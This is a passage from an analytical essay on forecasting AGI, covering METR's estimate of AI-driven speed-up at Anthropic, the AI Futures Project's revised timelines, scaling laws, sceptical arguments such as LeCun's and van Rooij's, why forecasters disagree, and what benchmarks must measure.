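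Three months later, METR's finding that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed changed the forecasts much more. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that the finding covered well-defined tasks and used March 2024 to October 2025 as its baseline. Anthropic's own index of benchmark results showed a speed-up of 1.9 times, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8, and METR thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3. METR attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI but warned that this share was very uncertain. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees had guessed that the newest model let them work up to 12 times faster, but METR treated those answers as very weak evidence.

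Lifland and colleagues converted these estimates into a 1.7-times speed-up due to AI alone. They calculated that this put progress five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, and moved their forecast to 2027. METR's estimate is more relevant to their model than a time horizon because it directly concerns the speed of AI research, but its weaknesses carry over to the forecast. METR noted that the index, which covers tasks that are easy to check, may exaggerate the real improvement. It also noted that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster. However, automating more research tasks could speed up progress further.

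Lifland and colleagues published quickly because they considered the matter urgent. They said the modelling might contain errors but doubted that any would overturn the main conclusion. Thezvi agreed that timelines should shorten but put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He also asked whether forecasters should be so sensitive to the exact points on one company's graph. Sarma and colleagues had already recommended that independent groups test influential models of this kind by attacking their core assumptions and comparing their predictions with what happens. Titotal ran a test of this kind and found problems that the model's builders had missed. Outsiders can also check the arithmetic in the November revision, but not METR's redacted evidence.

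## How are claims that AGI is possible or impossible defended?

Cotra's model and the time-horizon extrapolations both assume that people can build AGI. The extrapolations also assume that systems roughly like today's will become AGI if they keep improving. A simple defence of the first assumption, and the starting point of Cotra's model, is that brains are physical, so a machine could in principle do what they do. Anyone who rejects this has to name something that brains do and machines cannot, as Lucas tried to do with Gödel's theorem. But this defence doesn't show how to build such a machine, and most of the serious argument is now about whether current methods can produce one.

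### The scaling argument

The argument that current methods can produce AGI has two premises. The first is that AI systems, which have improved predictably as developers used more computation and data, will keep improving. The second is that the abilities that improve are general enough to become AGI. Sarma and colleagues treat the two as a single disagreement, but the premises need different evidence, and someone can accept the first while rejecting the second.

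Continuation rests on "scaling laws", which Jared Kaplan and colleagues described in 2020 and other researchers later refined. In a simplified form,

L = k × C^(−a)

where L is a language model's error in predicting the next word, C is the computation used to train it, and k and a are constants fitted to experiments. If a is 0.05, which is close to Kaplan's value, ten times as much computation lowers the error by about 11%. Halving it takes about a million times as much. Training computation for leading models has grown four- to sixfold a year since 2010, and at that rate a millionfold increase takes eight to ten years.

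The laws have held over several orders of magnitude, and their defenders see no reason why they should fail at any particular scale. That is a fair reason to expect the next step to resemble the last one. However, progress could slow even if the curve holds, because developers have to keep finding more computation and data. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that sometime between 2026 and 2032, language models will have used up the available high-quality public text written by people. Developers can generate artificial training data, but nobody yet knows whether it can fully replace human text. The case for continued progress would weaken if a much larger training run produced an error well above the predicted curve, or if developers could no longer afford such runs or find enough computation and data for them.

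Even a perfect record on next-word prediction would not establish that such prediction is sufficient for general intelligence, because L measures errors in text and no formula converts it into general intelligence. The relation between error and ability can also look erratic. Some abilities seem to appear suddenly as models grow, but researchers showed in 2023 that many of these jumps disappear under finer-grained scoring. Suppose a task has ten steps and a model must get all of them right. If its accuracy on each step rises steadily from 80% to 95%, its success on the whole task rises from about 11% to 60%, which can look like a sudden jump if only finished tasks are scored.

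The best evidence for sufficiency is that a single system, trained mostly on one kind of exercise, becomes competent in programming, mathematics, medicine and general knowledge, which earlier AI systems did not. The evidence against it is that models have failed on problems unlike those in their training data and have reasoned inconsistently over many steps. Sarma and colleagues think training runs costing $10 billion or more will be the most informative test. Sufficiency gains support if the resulting models handle unfamiliar problems robustly, and loses support if they score higher on familiar tasks but remain brittle on unfamiliar ones.

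Defenders also reply that AI will soon be good enough at research to invent whatever is missing. Some sceptics answer that the missing ideas require conceptual leaps that current systems cannot reliably make, so people will have to find them first. This dispute affects the AI Futures Project's forecasts, which depend on AI speeding up AI research. Faster engineering would bring AGI closer if the remaining work is mostly engineering, but it would help much less if progress depends on one missing idea.

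### What researchers think about scaling

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a leading scientific society, surveyed researchers for its March 2025 panel report. Of 475 respondents, 76% thought it unlikely or very unlikely that "scaling up current AI approaches" would yield AGI.

The AAAI question was about a method and included no date, so the result is not a forecast of slow progress, though sceptics often cite it as one. A respondent could answer "very unlikely" and still expect a new idea to produce AGI within fifteen years. In the AI Impacts survey of December 2024, researchers' combined forecast gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2042. That forecast is compatible with the AAAI result, even before allowing for the different samples.

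The phrase "current AI approaches" is also vague. From late 2024, companies made large gains by training language models to reason at length on problems with checkable answers. Believers in scaling can call this an incremental improvement because the underlying networks stayed much the same, while sceptics can call it the kind of innovation that scaling alone would never have supplied. Unless both sides agree beforehand on what counts as a new approach, each can cite these gains as evidence for its own view.

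### Kinds of limit

Sceptical arguments often sound more alike than they are. Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, sorts them by the kind of limit they assert:

| Kind of limit | Claim about human-level use of language | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Computability | no ordinary computer can produce it, however long it runs | the physicist Roger Penrose's argument from Gödel's theorem |
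| Complexity | a computer could produce it only with unrealistic resources | the philosopher Jerry Fodor's argument that thinking involves a problem that is intractable in general |
| Learnability | a workable program may exist, but a language model cannot learn it from a feasible amount of data | LeCun's argument about world models |
| Capacity | a language model cannot represent the necessary mechanism at all | the comparison of language models to "stochastic parrots" |
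| Category error | it is not a computational process | the claim that text alone cannot in principle teach meaning |

The phrase "stochastic parrots" comes from a 2021 paper by Emily Bender and colleagues. Guerzhoy reads it as an analogy with n-gram models, older programs that predict each word from a fixed number of preceding words. An n-gram model cannot add two arbitrary whole numbers, because the numbers can always be longer than the stretch of text it uses. If language models had the same limit, no amount of training would remove it. But the analogy fits language models best early in training and becomes less accurate as training continues, so evidence that a model has learned a general procedure for some task counts directly against the analogy.

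In Guerzhoy's analysis, many arguments about what machines can never do are really about learnability. They are less conclusive than they sound because what a system can learn depends on its design and data, which developers keep changing.

### LeCun on world models

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and for many years Meta's chief AI scientist, set out the best-known argument of this kind in 2022. He argues that an agent has to predict the results of its actions in order to plan, which requires an internal model of how the world works. In his view, training a system to predict the next word does not give it an adequate model, partly because text omits most of what people learn from seeing and handling things. He concludes that language models cannot reach human-level intelligence. He proposes an alternative, the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture, which learns by observing and predicts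 an abstract description of what comes next, leaving out unpredictable detail.

This is an objection to one route to AGI. LeCun said in 2024 that human-level AI "will take several years if not a decade" and could take much longer.

LeCun's second premise is the weaker one. Mathematical results suggest that a large enough neural network can represent almost any mechanism, including a world model, so as Guerzhoy points out, the dispute is about whether training on text would produce one. LeCun gives good reasons to think text is poorly suited to this, but they are not a proof. Developers also train many of their models on images and on the results of the models' own actions. This weakens his argument as a prediction about AI companies' products, although he could fairly reply that the companies have conceded that text was not enough.

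If a system trained mainly to predict words planned reliably in unfamiliar surroundings, that would be evidence against LeCun's view. GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 is partial evidence of such planning in simulation. But the test's environments are far simpler than a kitchen, and a robot that could work in any kitchen would be much stronger evidence. LeCun's supporters would also have to say how well a system must plan before they would credit it with a world model.

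### The intractability proof

In *Reclaiming AI as a theoretical tool for cognitive science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) say they have formally proved that creating systems with human-like or human-level cognition is computationally intractable, meaning that the resources required grow so quickly with the size of the problem that no realistic computer could supply them. They don't deny that cognition is a form of computation, but they conclude that engineers cannot recreate it in practice and that any AI systems built in the short run are "decoys".

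They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who has perfect data about human behaviour and can use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. The data consist of pairs, each with a situation s and what a person did in it. From these she has to find a program A, below a certain length, that satisfies

Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ| / |B| + ε(n)

B is the set of all possible behaviours, Bₛ is the subset that is appropriate in situation s, and n is the size of the situation's description. The fraction |Bₛ| / |B| is the chance that a behaviour picked at random is appropriate. The program only has to beat chance by a small margin, ε(n), which may shrink as situations get more complex, but not too fast.

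The proof connects this task to a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone receives sample inputs with yes-or-no labels and a guarantee that one of two things is true. Either a short, efficient program predicts every label correctly, or no short program does noticeably better than chance. Deciding which is true is intractable under standard assumptions in computer science. But a fast method for Dr Ingenia's task would decide it, because she could run the method on the samples and check whether it found a program that beat chance. Van Rooij and colleagues therefore infer that no such method exists.

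Guerzhoy (2024) argues in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* that the proof is flawed because the samples in the two problems come from different sources. In Perfect-vs-Chance, they can come from any source that a computer can sample efficiently. Dr Ingenia's method only has to work on human behaviour, which is highly structured, as when a record of people's chess moves obeys the rules of chess. Her method could succeed on such data but fail on the labels in Perfect-vs-Chance, and then it would not solve that problem. The proof works only if her method has to be able to learn from every source, and computer scientists have long known that no such method is feasible.

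Guerzhoy replaces human behaviour in the argument with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The mathematics stays the same, so the same reasoning would prove that computers cannot feasibly learn to classify those photographs, which they have done since 2012. It would even prove that they cannot learn to tell bright images from dark ones.

One possible repair is to argue that people can carry out any algorithm, so some human behaviour must be as hard to learn as a secret code. Guerzhoy doubts this because people have limited working memory and use pen and paper for long calculations, and learning may become much easier if the data include the intermediate steps. Another possible defence is that Dr Ingenia's conditions are more generous than any real engineer's, so the real task must be at least as hard as hers. But van Rooij and colleagues made her task easier in some respects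 and did not rule out having made it harder in others, for example by requiring success on every source of data.

Guerzhoy's criticism refutes the proof but, as he says, leaves open whether human-like behaviour is learnable. He also suggests that a successful proof is unlikely, because different designs suit different kinds of data and a proof would have to show that no design suits human behaviour. The networks that first mastered ImageNet, for example, suited photographs.

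He has since added an argument from evolution. If physical processes on Earth produced creatures that use language, either the task was tractable or something astronomically unlikely happened. This is a persuasive argument against the idea that nature faced an impossible search. It gives less reason to think that engineers could succeed in a limited time, because evolution had billions of years.

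Observations can't refute a theorem, but they can count against its application to AI. The word "decoy" lets van Rooij and colleagues dismiss any success as an imitation, so they would need to specify a test that decoys must fail. If a system that companies had trained in a few years then passed that test across many unfamiliar areas of life, their practical conclusion would be very hard to defend.

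### What people still supply

Roitblat (2025), in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, lists 17 contributions that people make to AI systems and one that the machine makes, the adjustment of parameters. People choose the training data, the structure of the network, the way it represents words, the training task, the measures of success, the problems to work on and the prompt. Roitblat calls the difference "anthropogenic debt" and argues that a system cannot be generally intelligent until it can do this work itself, since the work is among the problems that people solve.

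Roitblat draws on Herbert Simon's idea of a well-structured problem, which has a defined starting point, a defined set of moves and a clear test for a solution. Chess is one example, and computers mastered it after somebody thought of representing a game as a tree of possible moves. Reducing the harm from climate change is poorly structured, because people disagree even about which problem to solve. In Roitblat's view, AI succeeds at poorly structured problems only after a person has turned them into well-structured ones. In a 2024 study of medical diagnosis, for example, a language model working alone did better than doctors who had access to a model. The researchers had refined the prompt for the model working alone repeatedly, while the doctors wrote their own prompts in a few minutes, and Roitblat attributes the model's advantage to the people who wrote the better prompt.

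Insight problems are Roitblat's hardest case. He claims that current models can repeat published insights but cannot solve insight problems that have no known answer. One insight problem starts with a chessboard, whose 64 squares can be covered exactly by 32 dominoes, and asks whether 31 dominoes can cover the 62 squares left when two diagonally opposite corners are removed. A computer could try every arrangement. A person may notice that each domino covers one square of each colour, but the missing corners had the same colour, so 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other remain and no arrangement can work. The same insight settles the question for boards of other sizes, whereas a computer trying every arrangement would have to start again for each one.

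The list of contributions is a weaker objection than it looks because it includes decisions made in building a system as well as in solving a particular problem. People did not design their own brains either, and they rely on languages, schools and number systems that other people invented. "Parameter adjustment" describes how a network learns but reveals little about what it can do afterwards, just as "differences in reproduction" describes natural selection but not what an eye does.

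Roitblat's claim about unsolved problems is better because it could be proved wrong. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports that AI helped disprove a long-standing conjecture, a result described as the biggest AI has yet contributed to. That counts against the claim as Roitblat worded it, though how strongly depends on how the AI found the answer. A single counterexample can disprove a conjecture, and a search may find one without any new way of looking at the problem. A commentator quoted in the article complains that mathematicians want to learn something from an answer, not just have it. People had also chosen the conjecture and stated it precisely, the part of the work Roitblat cares most about.

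The evaluations that AI systems designed for METR were useless, which supports that part of Roitblat's argument because the task had no fixed moves and no automatic test of success. His argument would be much weaker if an AI system regularly picked its own research questions, found its own ways to represent them and produced results that specialists valued.

### Limits that sceptics named before 2025

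Sceptics have been naming specific limits for decades, and some of these can now be checked.

| Limit | When named | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Common sense in reading ambiguous pronouns | 2011 | passed as a test by 2025, when several models scored above 85% on a successor |
| Visual puzzles with rules not seen in training | by April 2024 | largely passed on one family of puzzles |
| Consistent reasoning over many steps | 2024 | passed in competition mathematics, less clear elsewhere |
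| Planning with a model of the world | 2022 | partly passed in software and simulations, unproven in everyday physical settings |
| Reliability | 2023 | still a limit |
| Supply of human-written text | 2024 | too early to say |

In the pronoun test, a program must work out, for instance, who "they" are in a sentence about councillors refusing demonstrators a permit because they feared violence. Its designers expected programs that relied on word statistics to fail. Roitblat accepts the programs' scores but denies that they show common sense, since a program may have learned that the words "councillors" and "fear" tend to occur together.

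In April 2024, according to the University of Cambridge's *accelerate spark data science residency* (2024), no machine could yet solve Bongard problems, in which the solver has to say what distinguishes one set of drawings from another. Machine learning was good at finding patterns in its training data but struggled with unfamiliar situations. The ARC puzzles were built to test that weakness, and Astra's score on their latest version largely refutes the claim for puzzles of that type. The evidence against it is weaker for Bongard's own problems. A 2018 program did fairly well on them, but only in a simplified version where it chose between two images instead of describing the distinction in words.

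Smithsonian Magazine reports that the best models solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Those problems require long chains of argument, so the general claim that language models cannot sustain them is no longer credible. The narrower claim that models are less reliable at this when nobody can check the steps fits METR's finding that AI systems do worse on work that depends on judgement.

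Some optimists also worried about reliability. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, said in 2023 that if language models disappointed economically, the most likely reason would be unreliability. METR has found that the tasks AI systems can complete with 80% success are much shorter than those they can complete with 50% success, and many jobs require far better than 80%. The length of tasks that AI systems complete reliably is growing, so this limit may be temporary.

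Most of the limits that AI has passed had been turned into tests with checkable answers. Developers can train for such tests, which helps explain why AI passed those limits first. The remaining limits may be harder to pass, or just harder to measure. This record is a good reason to distrust claims that language models will never pass a particular test, but a weaker reason to conclude that they will soon do everything else.

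### The missing account of general intelligence

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted in January 2026 that within one or two years AI models would perform at the level of Nobel laureates in several fields. He expects systems that are good at coding and research to help build their successors. Inferring from this that AGI is close requires the further premise that whatever makes a system excellent at research will also enable it to do everything else people do. The same premise is implicit in the words "general enough" in the scaling argument.

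Confident sceptics have a similar difficulty. Van Rooij and colleagues never define human-like behaviour mathematically, so they cannot prove that it is too complex to learn. Roitblat says he has no full theory of general intelligence, and he cites a collection of 70 definitions of intelligence as a sign that there is no agreed definition. He lists some things a theory would have to explain, such as how a solver finds a new way to represent a problem. The list gives him good reason to doubt that current systems are generally intelligent, but much less reason to think they are far from it. He acknowledges that only a small step might remain once the missing insights arrive.

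The need for a new idea does not imply a long wait either. OpenAI published its first GPT model in 2018, when few people expected much from predicting text, and seven years later language models were solving Olympiad problems. The next idea could take seven years or forty, and the arguments against current methods give no reason to prefer either figure.

Forecasters can avoid part of this difficulty by choosing an economic target. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) depends only on what work machines can do, not on what intelligence is, so someone who believes scaling is enough to reach it can defend that claim one kind of work at a time. A sceptic needs only one kind of work that machines will not master, and Roitblat's best candidate is deciding which problem is worth solving.

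## Why do forecasters who see the same evidence disagree?

The table applies the four-part test for a shared method to six forecasts still cited in 2026. An extra column lists conditions, because some of the dates depend on something else happening first. The Direct Approach, in the fourth row, is a model by the research group Epoch AI. It uses scaling laws to put an upper limit on the training compute that transformative AI would need, whereas Cotra used the brain. The last three rows follow the account in Sarma and colleagues.

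| Forecast | Target | Evidence | Inference | Conditions | Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute panel: 2050 | beats 90th-percentile professionals at non-physical work | each member's choice | judgement, then a median | AGI comes before 2100 | panel vote |
| Metaculus: October 2032 | one system passes a list of tests | each user's choice | judgement, then a weighted combination | none stated | test results |
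| AI Futures Project: 2027 | superhuman AI researcher | speed-up measured at Anthropic | model plus judgement | no deliberate slowdown | none agreed |
| Direct Approach: about 2033 | transformative AI | trends in spending, chips and algorithms | model | trends continue | none agreed |
| Amodei, January 2026: one to two years | Nobel-level work in several fields | AI's skill at coding and research | AI helps build its successors | none stated | none stated |
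| LeCun, 2024: "several years if not a decade" | human-level AI | gaps in language models | argument about world models | a new architecture | none stated |

No two rows have the same target, and only the first two have a scoring rule that an outsider could apply. The panel's rule is a vote, which critics dislike because forecasters must predict what people will say. A comment on *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* partly defends this approach, arguing that survey designers often ask people about others' views because this encourages honest answers. That may improve the forecasts, but it doesn't make a vote a better test of whether AGI exists.

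The conditions a forecast assumes are easy to overlook. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project admitted that it had never been clear whether its dates described what would happen or what would happen if AI advanced as fast as was technically feasible. Its supplementary materials implied the first, but some of its forecasters had been assuming the second, and all of them now do. The difference can be large. If someone gives a milestone a 50% chance by 2028 assuming nobody slows development, but also sees a 30% chance of a slowdown long enough to rule that out, their overall probability is 35%.

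### What remains when the question is the same

Different definitions explain part of the 18-year gap between Metaculus and the expert panel. Measuring how much of the gap is real disagreement requires asking different people the same question.

Superforecasters and experts in a 2022 forecasting tournament had months to exchange arguments, yet Sarma and colleagues report that the two groups still disagreed substantially about the risks of AI at the end. They also differed on when the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 20.5% chance by 2050 and the experts 45.5%, though there were at most 15 experts, so the exact gap means little. According to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, the 33 superforecasters also gave a median 25% chance of AGI by 2048 on the Metaculus definition. That is far later than Metaculus users expect now, but the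 superforecasters answered before ChatGPT came out, so the comparison doesn't separate differences between the forecasters from the effect of when they answered.

Forecasters on the 2026 panel also disagreed about a target that leaves almost no room for interpretation. The Forecasting Research Institute asked when an AI system would reach an eight-hour time horizon at 80% success on METR's tasks. The median expert said 2030, the median superforecaster 2028 and the median member of the public 2037. Superforecasters were more cautious than experts in 2022 but less cautious here, so the disagreement doesn't simply come from one type of forecaster always expecting slower progress.

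Experts also disagree with each other. In 2025, a quarter of the panel's experts gave AI an 81% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous math problems, by 2040, while another quarter gave it 30%. Careless answers probably don't explain the gap, since *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey.

### Why more evidence does not close the gap

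Two people can see the same result, reason correctly and stay almost as far apart as before. By Bayes' rule,

odds after = odds before × P(result | AGI by 2030) / P(result | no AGI by 2030)

Suppose one forecaster thinks AGI by 2030 is 80% likely and another thinks it is 20% likely. A new AI system then gets a record score on a benchmark, and both consider this 1.25 times as likely if AGI will arrive by 2030 as if it won't. The first moves to 83% and the second to 24%. Sarma and colleagues note that people on both sides of the scaling argument expect benchmark scores to keep rising, so another high score does little to settle the argument.

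Forecasters also differ over which measurements to trust. For its August update, the AI Futures Project had to estimate how much AI was speeding up software engineers at the leading companies. A METR study had found a speed-up of 1.04 to 1.2 times, but METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. A survey inside Anthropic gave an average of 4 times. The forecasters thought employees had probably overestimated, and Kokotajlo settled on 2 times.

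In his simple version of the model, an automated coder corresponds to a speed-up of 20, and the excess over 1 doubles every five months. If u is the speed-up today, the wait in months is

5 × log₂(19 / (u − 1))

If u starts at 2, the automated coder is 21 months away, in May 2028. If it starts at 4, Anthropic's figure, the wait is 13 months. If it starts at 1.04, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly the lowest plausible value, the wait is 44 months, until spring 2030. Kokotajlo has to use judgment to choose a starting value, and that choice can move the date by more than two and a half years.

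Self-reported speedups may be unreliable. In an earlier METR trial, experienced programmers took 19% longer when they used AI tools, but believed the tools had made them 20% faster. The AI Futures Project argues that if employees always exaggerate by about the same amount, the growth in their estimates is still informative, and Anthropic's rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. But the first figure is a median from staff selected as heavy users of the company's coding tool, and the second is a geometric mean from a later survey, so some of the growth may come from differences in how the figures were obtained.

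Even an undisputed measurement can fit several forecasts. Suppose everyone agreed that AI systems were doing a growing share of AI research. Some forecasters would expect this to compress years of progress into months, perhaps inside a company before outsiders noticed. Others would expect a gradual acceleration that the public could watch. Still others would expect shortages of hardware, data or theoretical insight to limit progress, however much of the research AI did. A growing share would fit all three views because, as Sarma and colleagues point out, companies may need more automation just to maintain their present pace.

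The AI Futures Project's forecasters share a model but disagree because each chooses his own inputs and then adjusts the result. In August, Lifland moved his date later to allow for mistakes in the model, Halstead lowered the chance of an automated coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, and Kokotajlo moved his date one month earlier. Such adjustments can easily change. In a comment on Kokotajlo and colleagues' April update, another forecaster first placed himself between Kokotajlo and Lifland. After looking more closely at his own numbers, he found that he was close to Lifland and remarked that his views were not very stable on reflection.

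### RAND's diagnosis

Sarma and colleagues attribute much of the problem to the field's immaturity. Nobody can check a forecaster's record on AGI, because no AGI forecast has resolved. There is also no empirical basis for deciding whether to give more weight to AI researchers, who know the technology, or to superforecasters, who know how to forecast. Most of the influential models come from a single team or individual, and nobody has systematically tried to reproduce them. Their results also depend heavily on uncertain quantities such as the brain's computing power. One critic of the biological anchors model observed that its calculations may do little to change the minds of people who start with different beliefs about these quantities.

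Their review is not systematic, and language models drafted most of it. The researchers chose what to cover from their own knowledge, since most of the work is on blogs, forums and forecasting platforms that no academic index covers. They also thank Cotra and Kokotajlo, whose forecasts they assess, for feedback. The review is therefore best read as an informed summary, with caution about its claims that nobody has done something. Titotal's critique of the *AI 2027* model, for instance, is at least a partial exception to such claims.

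### Forecasters with a stake in the answer

The companies that build AI are among its most confident forecasters. In March 2025, Anthropic told the American government that it expected "powerful AI systems" in late 2026 or early 2027. *The Economist*, quoted in Wladawsky-Berger (2025), suspected that some of the grandest claims have "at least one eye on marketing". This commercial motive gives outsiders a reason to want the evidence behind a forecast as well as the predicted date. It doesn't make the forecast wrong, though, and these companies see results before anyone else does.

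The largest technology companies planned to invest more than $300 billion in AI infrastructure in 2025, about 600 times what the most ambitious project of the 1980s boom received over a decade. Sarma and colleagues take this spending seriously as evidence for the companies' forecasts because the companies are risking their own money. But they note that the reasoning can be circular, since the companies that spend the most often make the boldest forecasts, and each seems to support the other. A company may also invest without believing its own forecast. If it thought AGI by 2030 was only 10% likely, but that losing the race would ruin it, heavy spending could still make sense.

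Forecasts can also change what they predict. Moore's law started as an observation, but the American semiconductor industry then planned its technology around it, and companies worked to keep up because they expected their competitors to. Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". An early date for AGI could likewise attract money and talent that bring AGI closer, or alarm governments into slowing it down. Either way, the outcome would partly reflect the forecast's influence, which makes it harder to judge the reasoning behind the date.

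### A field without agreed standards

Sarma and colleagues also consider a deeper explanation, that AGI forecasting resembles what the historian of science Thomas Kuhn called a pre-paradigmatic field, whose members lack shared standards for which questions to ask, what counts as evidence and how to interpret it. One of Kuhn's examples was early eighteenth-century research on electricity. Experimenters knew that electrified objects sometimes attract and sometimes repel each other, but some treated attraction as fundamental and explained repulsion as a kind of mechanical rebound. Benjamin Franklin's work later gave researchers a common starting point. If AGI forecasting is in a similar state, more data may not settle its disputes until somebody finds a better way to think about intelligence.

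The comparison fits only part of the field. The members of the expert panel disagree about AGI, but they could all forecast METR's time horizon for the end of 2026 and later see who was closest to the published number. But forecasters lack a standard for deciding what such a number implies about AGI. A system that outperforms people in 80% of domains might be very close to AGI or very far from it, depending on what is in the other 20%. Sarma and colleagues also use the phrase "Kuhnian crisis", which is less apt. Kuhn's crises happen when a field loses confidence in its agreed standards, and AGI forecasters have never had any.

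*Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) argues that the trouble starts with the concept of AGI, which is too contested to serve as a research goal and makes six existing problems in AI research worse. One is an illusion of consensus, in which people use the same word and assume that they want the same thing. Another is bad science. If researchers don't specify what they are looking for, almost any experiment can seem to support their claim, and no result can refute it. A third is the "goal lottery", in which a goal spreads because of incentives or luck rather than demonstrated worth. The paper also cites OpenAI's definition, which reduces a choice about what society needs to a question of economic value. It recommends that researchers pursue several specific goals and involve more disciplines in choosing them.

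This is a stronger argument against AGI as a goal than against forecasting it. A research field needs some agreement that its goal is good, whereas a forecaster only has to state a resolution criterion. People can score the forecast even if they think the criterion has nothing to do with intelligence. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues accept that contested concepts such as privacy and fairness can be useful, and that disagreements over them reveal conflicting values. If the field wants a unifying goal, they propose "supporting and benefiting human beings", which people could probably interpret in incompatible ways just as easily. But their warning about vague claims does apply to forecasts like Amodei's, which give no way to recognise Nobel-level work across several fields.

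### Are the forecasts mere opinion?

A critic could conclude from all this that a date for AGI is just somebody's opinion expressed as a number. One reply is that surveys, forecasting platforms and models have all moved towards earlier dates. But forecasters and AI companies watch the same AI systems, and they also share social networks and incentives, which Sarma and colleagues themselves warn can lead to the same errors. Sarma and colleagues also support their case with an "independent European policy assessment" that reached a similar conclusion, but it reviewed the same evidence and RAND published it too.

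The AI Futures Project makes a similar argument on a smaller scale. Its three methods for estimating when an automated coder will arrive, based on time horizons, revenue and coding speed-ups, gave almost the same date, and Kokotajlo took this as a reason for more confidence. He says he guessed the inputs without calculating the results first. But the same three people chose the inputs for all three methods, and the methods share the rest of the model. Kokotajlo also lengthened one of his estimates partly out of deference to Lifland and another researcher. The forecasters concede that they may have unconsciously favoured inputs that confirmed their existing views, and Lifland had seen the simple model's results before he set his inputs for the speed-up method. The agreement is mild evidence that the forecast doesn't depend on one indicator, but it does little to rule out a mistake in the assumptions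 that all three methods share.

The movement towards earlier dates was also less general in 2026 than it had been before:

- Kokotajlo had moved his AGI date from about 2027 to about 2030 in late 2025. His group's forecasts then became earlier in April, slightly earlier in August and much earlier in November, which brought him roughly back to where he had started.
- Metaculus users expected AGI in about 2033 at the beginning of the year and in October 2032 in July, which is hardly a change.
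- The expert panel raised its estimate of how much AI will matter by 2040 from 7.86 to 8.06 on a ten-level scale of technological impact. That question has no date for AGI in it, and the panel's date of 2050 has no earlier answer to compare with.
- AI Impacts published an earlier date for high-level machine intelligence in September, but from answers that researchers had given in December 2024.

Of these four, only the AI Futures Project moved its dates much earlier because of evidence from 2026, and its largest change relied on METR's study of a single company. The long-run movement since 2020 is real, but the newest and most dramatic dates don't come from several separate methods.

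A second reply is that using many methods protects against the errors of any one of them. For *Forecasting AI Progress*, a research agenda from 2020 that shares its main title with the later survey paper, Gruetzemacher and four colleagues asked specialists to rate methods for importance. A combination of statistics and judgement got the highest score, 4.52 out of 5, although only six people rated it. How much a combination helps depends on how far the errors overlap. If n methods each have a typical error σ, and the correlation between any two of their errors is ρ, the typical error of their average is

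σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ) / n)

Averaging three methods with unrelated errors reduces the typical error by 42%. If the errors had a hypothetical correlation of 0.7, averaging would reduce it by only 11%. A fourth method based on observing the same AI systems would add very little, so the most useful addition would be a method based on different evidence.

Tom Davidson built a method for Open Philanthropy in 2021 that ignores what current AI systems can do and reasons from how long people have tried to build AGI without success. In its simplest form it uses Laplace's rule of succession: after n failed attempts, the chance that at least one of the next m succeeds is m / (n + m + 1). If each year since the Dartmouth workshop in 1956 counts as one failed attempt, the chance of AGI by 2050 is 24 / 95, or about 25%. Davidson's fuller versions mostly give later dates than the other models. But the forecaster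 still has to decide what counts as an attempt. If it is a certain increase in the computing power used for research, the date can come as early as the 2030s, because that power has grown so fast.

The last reply is that every forecast of an unprecedented event includes some judgement, so relying on judgement can't be a fatal objection. That is true, but some forecasts need much more judgement than others. In 1995 the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig plotted the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965, extended the line, and correctly predicted that a program would overtake the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. They had to judge that the trend would continue, but they already knew what rating a program had to beat, because people and programs were rated on the same scale and Kasparov's rating was public. METR's time horizon gives AGI forecasters a similar trend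 to extend, but nobody knows what time horizon would correspond to AGI.

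## What must a measure of progress towards AGI get right?

The chess ratings that Russell and Norvig extended were a very good measure because they covered both people and programs, had no maximum, and predicted the results of future games. AGI forecasters have had nothing similar. The 2020 research agenda *Forecasting AI Progress* noted the lack of metrics for progress towards targets such as high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), and the specialists who contributed to it ranked the quality of metrics among the most important research topics. Researchers have since produced hundreds of tests. Several of the best known have failed in well-documented ways, and each failure points to something a measure of progress towards AGI must get right.

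### What a passed test shows

A test has construct validity to the degree that it measures the ability its designers say it measures. For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks for language models. Only 53.4% of the papers presenting these benchmarks offered any evidence of construct validity. Most defined the ability being tested, but almost half of those definitions were contested, as with "harmlessness". When two reviewers assessed the same paper, they agreed only moderately, so these percentages are approximate.

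The choice of tasks can undermine validity even when the definition is clear. For example, an exam that bans calculators uses small numbers to keep the arithmetic easy. A high score on it would not show how well a model handles larger numbers, on which language models perform worse.

Roitblat makes the more radical objection that a correct answer doesn't show how a system reached it, so anyone who infers general intelligence from a high score commits the fallacy of affirming the consequent. General intelligence would produce a high score, but so might something else, just as a student could pass an exam either by knowing the subject or by having the answer key.

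Roitblat applies this even to ARC-AGI, whose designer wanted puzzles that would resist memorisation. Each puzzle shows pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. Roitblat suggests that a developer could generate every grid pattern that fits the test's constraints, have people label the rules, and train a model to repeat the labels, in which case the people would have done all the abstract reasoning.

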